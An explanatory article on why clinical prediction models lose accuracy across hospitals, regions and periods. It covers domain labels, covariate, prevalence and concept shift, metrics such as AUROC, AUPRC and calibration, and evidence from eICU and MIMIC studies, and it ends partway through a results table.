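# Clinical prediction across patient cohorts when domain labels are missing

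## Clinical prediction models, patient cohorts and domain labels

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition or will have an outcome such as death in hospital. Researchers increasingly use machine learning to build these models from routine electronic health records (EHRs). A model that works on patients like those in its training data may work badly on patients from another hospital, region or period. Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that tries to prevent this without any data from the new setting.

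In *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) show how large the drop can be. They trained a model on intensive care records from the Northeast, South and West of the United States to predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 15 days of discharge. When they tested it on patients from the Midwest, it scored an AUROC of 0.510. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. An oracle model, which had the same design but was trained on Midwestern patients, scored 0.677 on the same test. That score isn't high, but it means the records contain some signal about readmission in the Midwest, and the first model captured almost none of it. Wu and colleagues picked the Midwest because a pilot study had found the largest gap there, so this is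 closer to a worst case than a typical one.

### From a health record to a prediction

An EHR is the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, measurements, treatments and visits. Much of it is structured data, including billing codes for diseases and procedures, laboratory results, drug orders and roughly hourly vital signs. The rest is free text, such as progress notes and discharge summaries. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a Boston database with a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission.

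Wu and colleagues represent a visit as a list of events, $x = [e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_m]$, where $m$ is the number of events. In one of their examples, the events are acute embolism, atrial fibrillation, ultrasound, CT scan, ECG and intravenous heparin. Each event has a type, such as diagnosis, procedure or medication. A neural network converts each event into a vector, combines the vectors, and outputs a probability. The outcome $y$ is positive if the patient returned within 15 days and negative otherwise.

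The prediction task also needs a fixed prediction time, because $x$ may include only events from before that time. Wu and colleagues predict 15-day readmission in both the US-wide data and a second database, from Boston. They make the prediction 12 hours after admission in the US-wide data but at discharge in the Boston data, so the Boston model can use data from far more of the visit.

A cohort is the set of patients on whom a model is trained, tested or used, and it depends on researchers' selection criteria as well as on geography. Wu and colleagues used the US-wide eICU database and kept adults up to age 89 whose stay lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. This left 116,075 patients, and about 4% of the visits ended in death. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, started from the same database but kept only each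 patient's first intensive care stay and excluded anyone who died in the first 48 hours. This left 30,680 patients, of whom 11.48% died in hospital. Two papers on "mortality prediction on eICU" may therefore cover quite different patients.

### Domains, and labels for them

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define a domain as data drawn from one joint distribution $P_{XY}$ of inputs and outcomes. This distribution describes how common each kind of patient is and how often each kind has the outcome. Two hospitals are different domains if one treats older patients, or if their patients have the same recorded characteristics but return to hospital at different rates. Some authors use the term "environment" instead of "domain".

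A model is trained on source data, with distribution $P_s$, and later used or tested on target data, with distribution $P_t$. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. In Wu and colleagues' cohort, the readmission rate was 10% in the Midwest, 11% in the South, 17% in the Northeast and 29% in the West, so the outcomes alone establish a shift.

A domain label is a recorded value, such as a hospital number, that identifies which domain a patient belongs to. The term is easily confused with "label" in the usual machine-learning sense, which means the outcome $y$. A dataset can have an outcome for every patient but no domain labels.

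A latent domain affects the data, but no field in the dataset identifies it. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (Matsuura and Harada, 2019) studies latent domains in images, where a collection gathered from the web may mix photographs and drawings without labeling them as such. Latent domains among patients can be much more specific. Wu and colleagues give the example of older men with a history of smoking and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes.

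### Two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the source:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_s}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $f(x)$ is the risk it predicts for a patient with record $x$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for the mismatch between $f(x)$ and $y$. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With this loss, a predicted risk of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the patient returns and 1.61 if not. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over patients drawn from $P_s$, which in practice is the average over all patients in the pooled training set. Choosing the model that minimises this average loss is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

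Domain generalisation has a different aim, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f), \qquad R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Each domain $e$ has a distribution $P^e$, and the risk $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on that distribution. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains all possible domains, including those that supplied no training data. The best model is the one with the lowest maximum risk across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

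ERM and the worst-domain criterion can select different models. Suppose 900 source patients come from hospital A and 100 from hospital B. One model has an average loss of 0.20 at A and 0.60 at B; another has 0.28 at A and 0.30 at B. Over all 1,000 patients, the first averages 0.24 and the second 0.282, so ERM selects the first. The worst-domain criterion selects the second, because its higher hospital average is 0.30, compared with 0.60 for the first. We can't calculate the hospital averages without knowing which patients came from B, and this is the basic reason so many methods need domain labels.

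A model can also improve its pooled average by relying on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the outcome in some domains but not in others. Zhang and colleagues created an extreme example by adding to each record a copy of the outcome that was mostly correct in the training regions and mostly wrong in the test region. Their ERM model relied on the copy and ranked test patients worse than chance.

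No one can compute the maximum over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, because that set includes domains with no data. Every method therefore has to assume that something stays constant from the source domains to the rest, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that this assumption differs between algorithms. In practice, researchers hold one domain out of training and measure the risk there, which is a much weaker test than the formula requires. Wang and colleagues define the goal more modestly, as the lowest error on an unseen test domain.

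Some theory suggests that domain labels are worth having. Wang and colleagues review a result that assumes source and target domains are random draws from a common population of domains. The result bounds the error in estimating a model's average risk across that population, and the bound is generally tighter for $M$ separate domains of $n$ patients each than for a single pool of $Mn$ patients. But a looser bound doesn't prove that pooling does worse, and the result concerns models that take the domain's input distribution as an additional input, which most clinical models don't.

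Domain adaptation is a related problem in which the model is adjusted with target data, with or without recorded outcomes, whereas domain generalisation uses no target data before the test. Zhang and colleagues call adaptation without outcomes "unsupervised domain adaptation" and adaptation with outcomes "transfer learning". A hospital that starts using a bought-in model with no local data prepared faces a generalisation problem. If it first refits the model on last year's admissions, it is doing adaptation.

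### Scoring a model

External validation tests a model on patients from a different place, period or setting than the training data, while internal validation uses patients from the same population. Three measures are common, and five invented patients are enough to show how they work.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Returned within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | no |
| C | 0.5 | no |
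| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no |

AUROC compares every patient who returned with every patient who did not, which makes six pairs. Patient A ranks above B, C and E, and patient D ranks above E only. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. A standard approximation goes down the ranking and averages the precision at each patient who returned. Precision is 1/1 at A and 2/4 at D, so the average is 0.75. According to *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020), guessing scores the proportion of positive cases, which here is 2/5, or 0.4.

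The outcome rate affects the two measures differently. If each of the three patients who did not return is replaced with ten identical ones, the AUROC is still 0.67, because its meaning does not depend on the outcome rate. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also makes this point. The AUPRC falls to 0.55, and the guessing score falls to 2/32, about 0.06. An AUPRC therefore means little without the outcome rate. In the Midwest case, about 10% of visits led to readmission, so the model's AUPRC of 0.104 was again roughly what guessing would score. The oracle model reached 0.219.

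Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. The five patients have an average predicted risk of 0.5 and an actual rate of 0.4, so the model overstates risk somewhat. Dividing every prediction by ten keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC and AUPRC do not change, but the average prediction falls to 0.05 and the model now badly understates risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the risks from a real ovarian cancer model are divided by 100. Surgeons may choose the more extensive operation when that model puts the risk of malignancy at 10% or more, so after the division even the women at highest risk would not receive it.

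Van Calster and colleagues include AUROC and a calibration plot among the essentials to report, and they criticize AUPRC, partly because it mixes ranking with prevalence. Wu and colleagues report AUROC and AUPRC but not calibration. This omission matters because readmission rates are up to 29% in the source regions but 10% in the target, the Midwest. Unless the inputs account for the difference, a model that is right on average in the source will overstate risk in the Midwest, and neither AUROC nor AUPRC would reveal the error.

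### The public datasets

Much of the published work uses the same few intensive care databases.

MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adult patients in critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital and also covers the emergency department. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) report in *MIMIC-IV* that version 3.1 includes 364,627 patients and 94,458 intensive care stays from 2008 to 2022, though Wu and colleagues used an earlier release that ended in 2019. Moving a model from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV therefore tests it at the same hospital, and because the periods overlap, the test may include some of the same patients.

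eICU is the multi-hospital one. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, describe 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. HiRID comes from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, and Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, report almost 34,000 admissions between 2008 and 2016, with most bedside readings taken every two minutes. Its identifiers do not link repeat admissions by the same patient, which rules it out for readmission models.

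### Which label is missing

Two of the databases above include domain labels. eICU records a hospital for every patient and a region for most, and MIMIC-IV records a three-year admission period. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that such labels are usually absent from EHR datasets, which, taken literally, is wrong for these two. Hu and colleagues' fuller objection is that groupings like these are too broad and miss clinical differences among the patients within them.

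The label that is often missing is the one for the grouping that governs how inputs relate to outcomes. Call that grouping $d$. A model that has no access to $d$ can at best learn

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(y \mid x, d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

which is the average of the groups' risks, weighted by how common each group is among patients with record $x$. Say that patients with a given record return 10% of the time if they belong to group 1 and 30% of the time if they belong to group 2. If the source has equal numbers of each, the correct prediction there is 20%. If nine in ten such patients in the target belong to group 2, the correct prediction is 28%. Neither group has changed, and yet the model is now wrong. A hospital label helps only so far as the hospitals differ in their mix of the two groups, and it never says which group a particular patient is in.

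Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with fever, which is an expected symptom of a viral infection but a bad sign in a patient with heart failure. This example is slightly too easy because both diagnoses are in the record, so a flexible enough model with enough patients of each kind could learn the distinction through ordinary training. The problem is harder when nothing in $x$ reveals the group, or when the source contains too few patients from it.

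The grouping that matters can also depend on the outcome being predicted. On the same split of eICU, with the Midwest held out, the model for death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.839 for its oracle, a far smaller gap than the one for readmission. Wu and colleagues suggest that hospitals in different places may have different criteria for readmitting patients. If so, region is a proxy for something that matters much more for predicting readmission than death, and domain labels that suit one model may be of little use to the other.

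## Why patient cohorts differ between hospitals and over time

A model trained at one hospital can predict poorly at another because the patients are different, because the outcome is more or less common, or because the same record implies a different risk. Each of these changes the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of records and outcomes, but they have different clinical causes and remedies. They are also easy to confuse, especially when the dataset omits something important about the patients.

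### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the mix of patients, or how common each kind of record is. $P(y \mid x)$ is the risk of the outcome for a patient with record $x$. $P(y)$ is the prevalence of the outcome, and $P(x \mid y)$ is how common each kind of record is among patients with the outcome and, separately, among those without it.

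A covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, a prevalence shift (also called a "label shift" or "prior probability shift") is a change in $P(y)$, and a concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Authors disagree about what else may change at the same time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) starts from strict definitions, under which $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same in a covariate shift and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same in a prevalence shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) drops such conditions, so two cohorts can show several shifts at once. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since Butler and colleagues also think combined shifts are the usual case in healthcare.

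Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, compare six cohorts of patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They rely on an identity that separates a combined shift into two factors. For a source $s$ and a target $t$, it is

$$\frac{P_t(x,y)}{P_s(x,y)} = \frac{P_t(y \mid x)}{P_s(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P_t(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

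Suppose 10% of patients in the source cohort are over 80, and 20% of those die. In the target cohort, 20% are over 80, and 25% of those die. Patients who are over 80 and die therefore make up 2% of the source cohort and 5% of the target cohort, a 2.5-fold increase. The proportion of patients over 80 is 2 times higher in the target cohort and their risk of death is 1.25 times higher, which multiply to 2.5. This calculation measures both differences but doesn't identify their causes.

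### Differences in the mix of patients

Demographic differences between hospitals are the easiest to find. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes several hospitals in the eICU database. Hospital 443 tends to have younger patients and more African American patients, while hospital 283 has older patients and more whose ethnicity is unknown or "other". Hospital 208 is about average.

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays and found that the data differed significantly between every pair. They used an algorithm that infers possible causal links from patterns of statistical dependence. It linked the hospital directly to age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements, and only indirectly to the others. Region, number of beds and teaching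 status explained only some of the variation. Patient load, budget constraints and the local population's economic circumstances might also contribute, but the database has no fields for them, so researchers can't check this with eICU alone.

Referral and admission policies also determine who enters a dataset. Patients in hospital are usually sicker than those who see a general practitioner, and many are there because a general practitioner judged that they needed hospital care. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) treat moving a model between these settings as a different problem from moving it between hospitals. In their terms, applying a model from Manchester's hospitals to all UK hospitals tests its generalisability, while applying it to primary care tests its transportability.

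Insurance, like an admission policy, can determine which patients are in a cohort. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) used a large US claims database to study people under 65 with commercial insurance. A model trained on that cohort would have no data on older people or the uninsured.

Researchers also change the makeup of a cohort when they keep only patients with enough data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Severely ill patients (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as healthy patients (class 1). Requiring complete laboratory data will therefore tend to select sicker patients, to a degree that depends on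 how much testing the hospital does.

A covariate shift alone would not make a model wrong if it had learned the correct risk for every record, because the shift only changes how common each record is. But no model has learned the risk that completely, and predictions are least reliable for kinds of patients who were rare or absent in the source. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model developed in adults and then tested in children.

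### Differences in how common the outcome is

The table shows a hypothetical model applied to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. The model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who will have the outcome (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 90% of those who will not (its specificity).

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 30 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 24 |
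| Patients without the outcome | 900 | 970 |
| False alarms | 90 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80/170 = 47% | 24/121 = 20% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, but 47% of alarms are correct at one and only 20% at the other. The example also shows why the three kinds of shift are not independent. If we treat the alarm as the input $x$, $P(x \mid y)$ is unchanged but $P(y \mid x)$ falls. A pure prevalence shift always changes the risk associated with an informative input.

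In practice, prevalence rarely changes on its own. Wan and colleagues cite a diagnostic rule for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, that came from secondary care. In primary care, where the condition is less common, the rule's sensitivity and specificity were lower too. If both also fell in the example above, fewer than 20% of alarms would be correct.

Prevalence varies a good deal even among intensive care units. In Singh and colleagues' data from 179 hospitals, the middle half had death rates between 3.9% and 9.3%. Some variation in prevalence comes from differences in the causes of disease. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, use heart attacks as an example. A blocked artery kills heart muscle in the same way everywhere, but diet, exercise, genetics and exposure to medication differ between places and affect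 how many people have blocked arteries. They also point out that one outcome may cover several subtypes, some easier to predict than others. A model can do better at a new hospital if the easier subtype is more common there.

Prevalence also differs because researchers define or count the outcome differently. A study that follows patients for a year will record more deaths than one that follows the same patients for a month. The definition of sepsis changed from one that relied on signs of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to one based on organ dysfunction (Sepsis-3). A sepsis model from the EHR supplier Epic performed poorly on external data, which Lasko and colleagues attribute partly to a more careful definition of sepsis in that data.

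An outcome can also have the same definition at two hospitals and still mean different things. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* defines a prolonged stay as more than four days. Whether a patient stays longer than that depends partly on the hospital's discharge criteria and bed management, how surgeons manage chest tubes, and whether the patient has support at home. Readmission has the same problem, since hospitals may differ in whom they readmit.

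### Differences in what a record implies

Differences in treatment can cause concept shift, since patients with identical records have different prospects if one hospital treats them better. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. Patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive than the others, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. Lasko and colleagues see this mainly as a mismatch between what the model predicted and what its users wanted to know, which was who could safely go home. But the example also suggests that at a hospital that did not give asthma patients priority, asthma would no longer go with lower risk, and a model that had learned the original pattern would underestimate these patients' risk of death.

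A useful model can itself cause this kind of shift. Ploddi and colleagues note that if doctors act on its predictions and outcomes improve, the relationship the model learned gradually stops holding.

Cohorts can also differ because of how patients are measured. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. The investigators first try importance weighting, which gives more influence to patients from the first hospital who resemble those at the second. This doesn't help because the problem is in the readings, which need calibrating, rather than in the mix of patients. The same problem arises when one clinic weighs and measures its patients and another asks them for their height and weight, or when two doctors score the same patient differently on the Glasgow Coma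 Scale, a measure of consciousness.

Better diagnosis can change the meaning of an input without changing anyone's health. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer, in which more sensitive tests move patients from one recorded stage to another. Suppose 100 patients are recorded as early stage. Ten of them have undetected spread, and 4 of those ten die, compared with 9 of the other 90. Another 100 patients are recorded as late stage, and 60 of them die. If a better scanner reclassifies the ten as late stage, the death rate falls from 13% to 10% in the early group and from 60% to 58% in the late group. The total is still 73 deaths, but each recorded stage now goes with a lower risk.

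Differences in codes and units can look like clinical differences between hospitals. Hospitals that use the same standard vocabulary for laboratory tests may still choose different codes for equivalent tests, and some datasets mix units for the same test. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* studied a model for acute kidney injury across six sites, each of which used a different set of codes for the same injectable solution of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Only the training site's codes gave a signal strong enough for the model to pick up, so patients at the other five sites could receive the drug without the model registering it properly.

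In October 2015, US hospitals and insurers moved from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10), the country's largest coding change in recent years. The number of available diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Ellis and colleagues followed the claims of more than 18 million people across the switch and found no notable change in their age, sex or type of insurance plan. But under the grouping of codes that the US government uses to adjust payments to insurers, the recorded rate of heart attack rose at once by 131.5%, and that of diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%.

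The diabetes figure arose largely because ICD-10 has single codes that link diabetes to another condition, such as low blood sugar. Under ICD-9, doctors coded the two separately, and the grouping did not necessarily count the other condition as a complication. The heart attack figure arose more from the grouping than from the codes, because in 2015 the grouping added a type of heart attack that it had previously left out of that category. Another widely used grouping, which had always included that type, showed no meaningful change. A modeller who groups codes to simplify the data can therefore create or avoid a shift through the choice of grouping.

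Most conditions changed less than this. In the payment grouping, 20 of 127 categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of Medicare inpatients in which the sudden changes ranged from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 10.9%, and a study of military veterans in which most of 34 chronic conditions were largely consistent across the switch. Because the large changes are concentrated in particular diagnoses, a modeller has to check the ones that matter for the outcome being predicted.

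Some well-known tests of models over time span the coding change. Wu and colleagues used MIMIC-IV patients admitted after 2014 as the target and all earlier patients as the source, so the coding change fell within the target period. They turned the name of each code into a vector so the model could process codes absent from its training data. Even so, the performance drop they measured may combine changes in patients and care with changes in coding. A new disease causes a more extreme version of the problem. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own before April 2020, so hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

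### Records of care as well as physiology

An EHR contains a white blood cell count only if somebody ordered one. The order depends on what a doctor suspected, when the laboratory was open and what the hospital routinely does. So the record is partly a log of decisions about the patient, and those decisions can predict the outcome.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information decisions about ordering tests carry. Using data on 669,452 patients from two Boston hospitals and 272 types of laboratory test, they predicted whether each patient would be alive about three years later. For each type of test, they compared two sets of inputs. The first was the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The second was the hour and day of the order and the time since any earlier test of the same type. For 174 types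 of test, either set improved on a model using only age, sex and race. In 118 of those (68%), timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm had higher survival rates even when the result was abnormal, at 93.0% for a low count and 91.4% for a high one. Doctors at these hospitals seldom ordered the test in the middle of the night unless they were worried about a patient. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the pattern.

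Agniel and colleagues found much the same for readmission within 30 days. Among patients who had two consecutive tests of the same type, the timing of the tests predicted readmission better than their results did for 56 of 70 test types. Each model used only one type of test, so the study does not show that timing would matter more than results in a model with access to the full record.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. They gave their model demographic and provider details plus first-day charges, which list the tests, drugs and procedures a patient received but not the results. The model reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. For readmission within 30 days, the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.77. The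 comparison is rough because the published model came from only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. Still, most of the predictive signal seems to be available from what clinicians did.

Hospitals have different testing routines, which can cause shifts between patient cohorts. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals commonly draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds. A model that has learned to associate a 4 am blood test with higher risk will overstate risk at a hospital where everyone's blood is routinely drawn at that time. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to biology. Later work showed that at least part of it arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

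Missing values also reflect how hospitals work. If doctors order a test only when they suspect a problem, a missing result is weak evidence that the patient is well. If the laboratory is short of staff, a missing result may be unrelated to the patient's health. Singh and colleagues filled gaps with the average value, which is a common approach, but this does not make hospitals comparable, because the average still comes from patients whom doctors chose to test.

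Lasko and colleagues warn that removing every input that reflects local practice could be disastrous for performance, because such patterns may be nearly everywhere in clinical data. Agniel and colleagues also object to treating these patterns as noise. The information is real and useful at the hospital where the model learned it, which is why ordinary training uses it.

### When the group is missing from the record

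When a dataset does not record a group, a change in the mix of patients can pass for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Take the fever example from Wu and colleagues and add invented risks of death: 2% for patients with a viral infection and 20% for patients with heart failure. At hospital A, 80% of patients with a fever have a viral infection and 20% have heart failure. At hospital B the shares are reversed. If the model has no access to the diagnosis, the correct risk for a patient with a fever is

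$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 5.6\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 16.4\%$$

Patients with a fever are almost three times as likely to die at hospital B. When the dataset records only fever and death, this is a concept shift. If we add a column for the diagnosis, the risks of 2% and 20% apply at both hospitals, and the same patients show a covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends on which variables the dataset records as well as on what happened to the patients.

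The fever data are also consistent with other explanations. Suppose hospital B had the same 80/20 mix as hospital A but faced a more dangerous virus that killed 15.5% of the fever patients it infected. The overall risk would again be 16.4%. Butler and colleagues note more generally that a changed mechanism, a changed mix of some unrecorded factor and a selection effect can all produce the same statistical pattern, though each needs a different solution. Adding the diagnosis to the model would solve the problem of the reversed shares but not that of the new virus, because the model would still predict a 2% risk for viral infection.

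Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that surgical cohorts may differ in genomic alterations that the datasets do not record. Wan and colleagues describe work on sleep apnoea that compared the general population with patients referred to sleep clinics. Matching people from the general population to the clinic patients on every measured characteristic did not make the predictions equivalent, because the measurements did not capture everything that leads a doctor to refer someone.

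### Questions for telling the shifts apart

A comparison of two datasets should start with the procedures that produced them. It should check whether both used the same inclusion criteria, prediction time and outcome definition, and whether a code set, device, laboratory method or treatment guideline changed between them. Wan and colleagues offer a similar checklist covering eligibility, sampling, measurement and missing data. They recommend it even when the data look alike, because different processes can produce similar distributions.

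Outcome data aren't needed to check whether the inputs differ, or whether a difference comes from the patients or from how their data were recorded. An average creatinine level about 88 times higher at one hospital suggests that it uses different units. If a diagnosis becomes twice as common in a single month, the coding probably changed, whereas an ageing population changes the data gradually. It also helps to compare test-ordering rates separately from test results, because a change in ordering can alter the recorded results even if the patients are the same.

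If two hospitals use the same outcome definition, a modeller can tell from outcome counts alone whether prevalence differs between them. To find out whether prevalence is the only difference, the modeller must also compare the hospitals' records for patients who had the outcome and, separately, for those who did not. If the cases at one hospital are milder, correcting for prevalence alone will not account for the whole difference.

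Checking whether patients with the same record have the same risk at two hospitals requires outcomes linked to individual records from both. Importance weighting provides a partial check, because it should help if only the mix of recorded characteristics differs. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tried this with models that performed worse outside the site where they were trained. The inputs differed between sites, but weighting for the difference brought almost no improvement. This suggests that more than the recorded mix differed, although weighting can also fail when the cohorts have too few similar patients.

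If the risks differ, the existing columns can't show whether an unrecorded group accounts for the difference, so somebody has to collect the missing information for at least a sample of patients. In the fever example, doctors could read the charts of several hundred patients with a fever at each hospital and note the diagnosis. If about 2% of patients with a viral infection and about 20% of those with heart failure died at each hospital, the mix of diagnoses differs between the hospitals. If deaths among patients with a viral infection are far more common at hospital B, the modeller should look for a difference in the virus or the treatment, or for another group that the charts don't reveal.

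## Measuring what a shift does to a model

A model can score lower at a new hospital because of different kinds of shift, or because the new patients are harder to predict. Telling these causes apart takes more than one comparison and more than one measure of performance.

### Internal, external and oracle scores

The simplest measure of a shift's effect is the drop in a model's score from held-out source patients to target patients. Suppose the AUROC falls from 0.80 at the source hospital to 0.70 at the target. If an oracle model with the same inputs reaches only 0.71 at the target, most of the drop occurs because outcomes are harder to predict for those patients, and better training on the source could have recovered little of it. If the oracle reaches 0.79, almost all of the drop was avoidable in principle.

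Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for childhood anaemia in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, using surveys of 68,856 children in 16 countries. Models trained and tested within one country had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.76, depending mostly on the country. Models trained on 15 countries and tested on the remaining one had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.69. Scores in Liberia and Sierra Leone were low even when the models had trained on children from those countries, so a low score there is weak evidence that a model trained elsewhere has failed to transfer.

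An oracle's performance is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because the oracle may have far less training data than the model it is compared with. Armenia's data covered 1,313 children, while the model trained without Armenia could use data on more than 67,000. An oracle trained on so little data may understate the performance that is achievable.

### Why ranking and calibration move separately

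AUROC depends on how the inputs differ between patients with and without the outcome, $P(x \mid y)$, while calibration depends on the risk of the outcome given the inputs, $P(y \mid x)$. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that which of the two stays the same when the mix of patients changes depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs.

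A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A new mix of patients changes $P(x)$ but can leave $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes. A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain. In this case, a new mix of patients can be a pure prevalence shift, which makes the model miscalibrated without changing its AUROC.

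Van Amsterdam simulates patients in screening, general practice and hospital. In the diagnostic case, the disease affects 20%, 33% and 50% of patients in the three settings. A single measurement averages 1 in people with the disease and 0 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best possible AUROC is 0.76 in every setting. But a measurement of 0.5 is equally likely with or without the disease, so a patient with that measurement has a risk equal to the local prevalence. A model trained in screening would predict 20% for that patient in hospital, where the true risk is 50%.

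A lower AUROC doesn't prove that a model has learned something false, as the prognostic case shows. Even a model that predicts the exact risk for every simulated patient has an AUROC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. The average risk is one in three in both general practice and hospital, but the hospital patients' risks are closer together, so those patients are harder to rank.

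There is less evidence from real models. Van Amsterdam examined 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models and found that AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models. Models built from health records also tend to mix causes, such as age, with effects, such as a laboratory result that the disease has already altered, and the theory does not guarantee that either calibration or AUROC will stay stable across cohorts for these models.

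A sepsis model for primary care did follow the diagnostic pattern in one test. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.84 among 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, where 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the model predicted.

### Mortality models across the eICU hospitals

Singh and colleagues measured ranking, calibration and errors in subgroups together. Their cohort had 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals. They trained a logistic regression model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, then tested it at the other nine. The models predicted death in hospital from 14 inputs recorded in the first 24 hours: age, whether the stay was for planned surgery, and 12 physiological measurements. Each of the ten hospitals contributed 1,631 stays, so that differences in sample size could not explain the results. They repeated the process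 on 100 random samples. They also pooled hospitals into four US regions and tested models across regions.

The table gives the median result, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Measure | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the test site | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change from internal AUROC | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
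| Calibration slope at the test site | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
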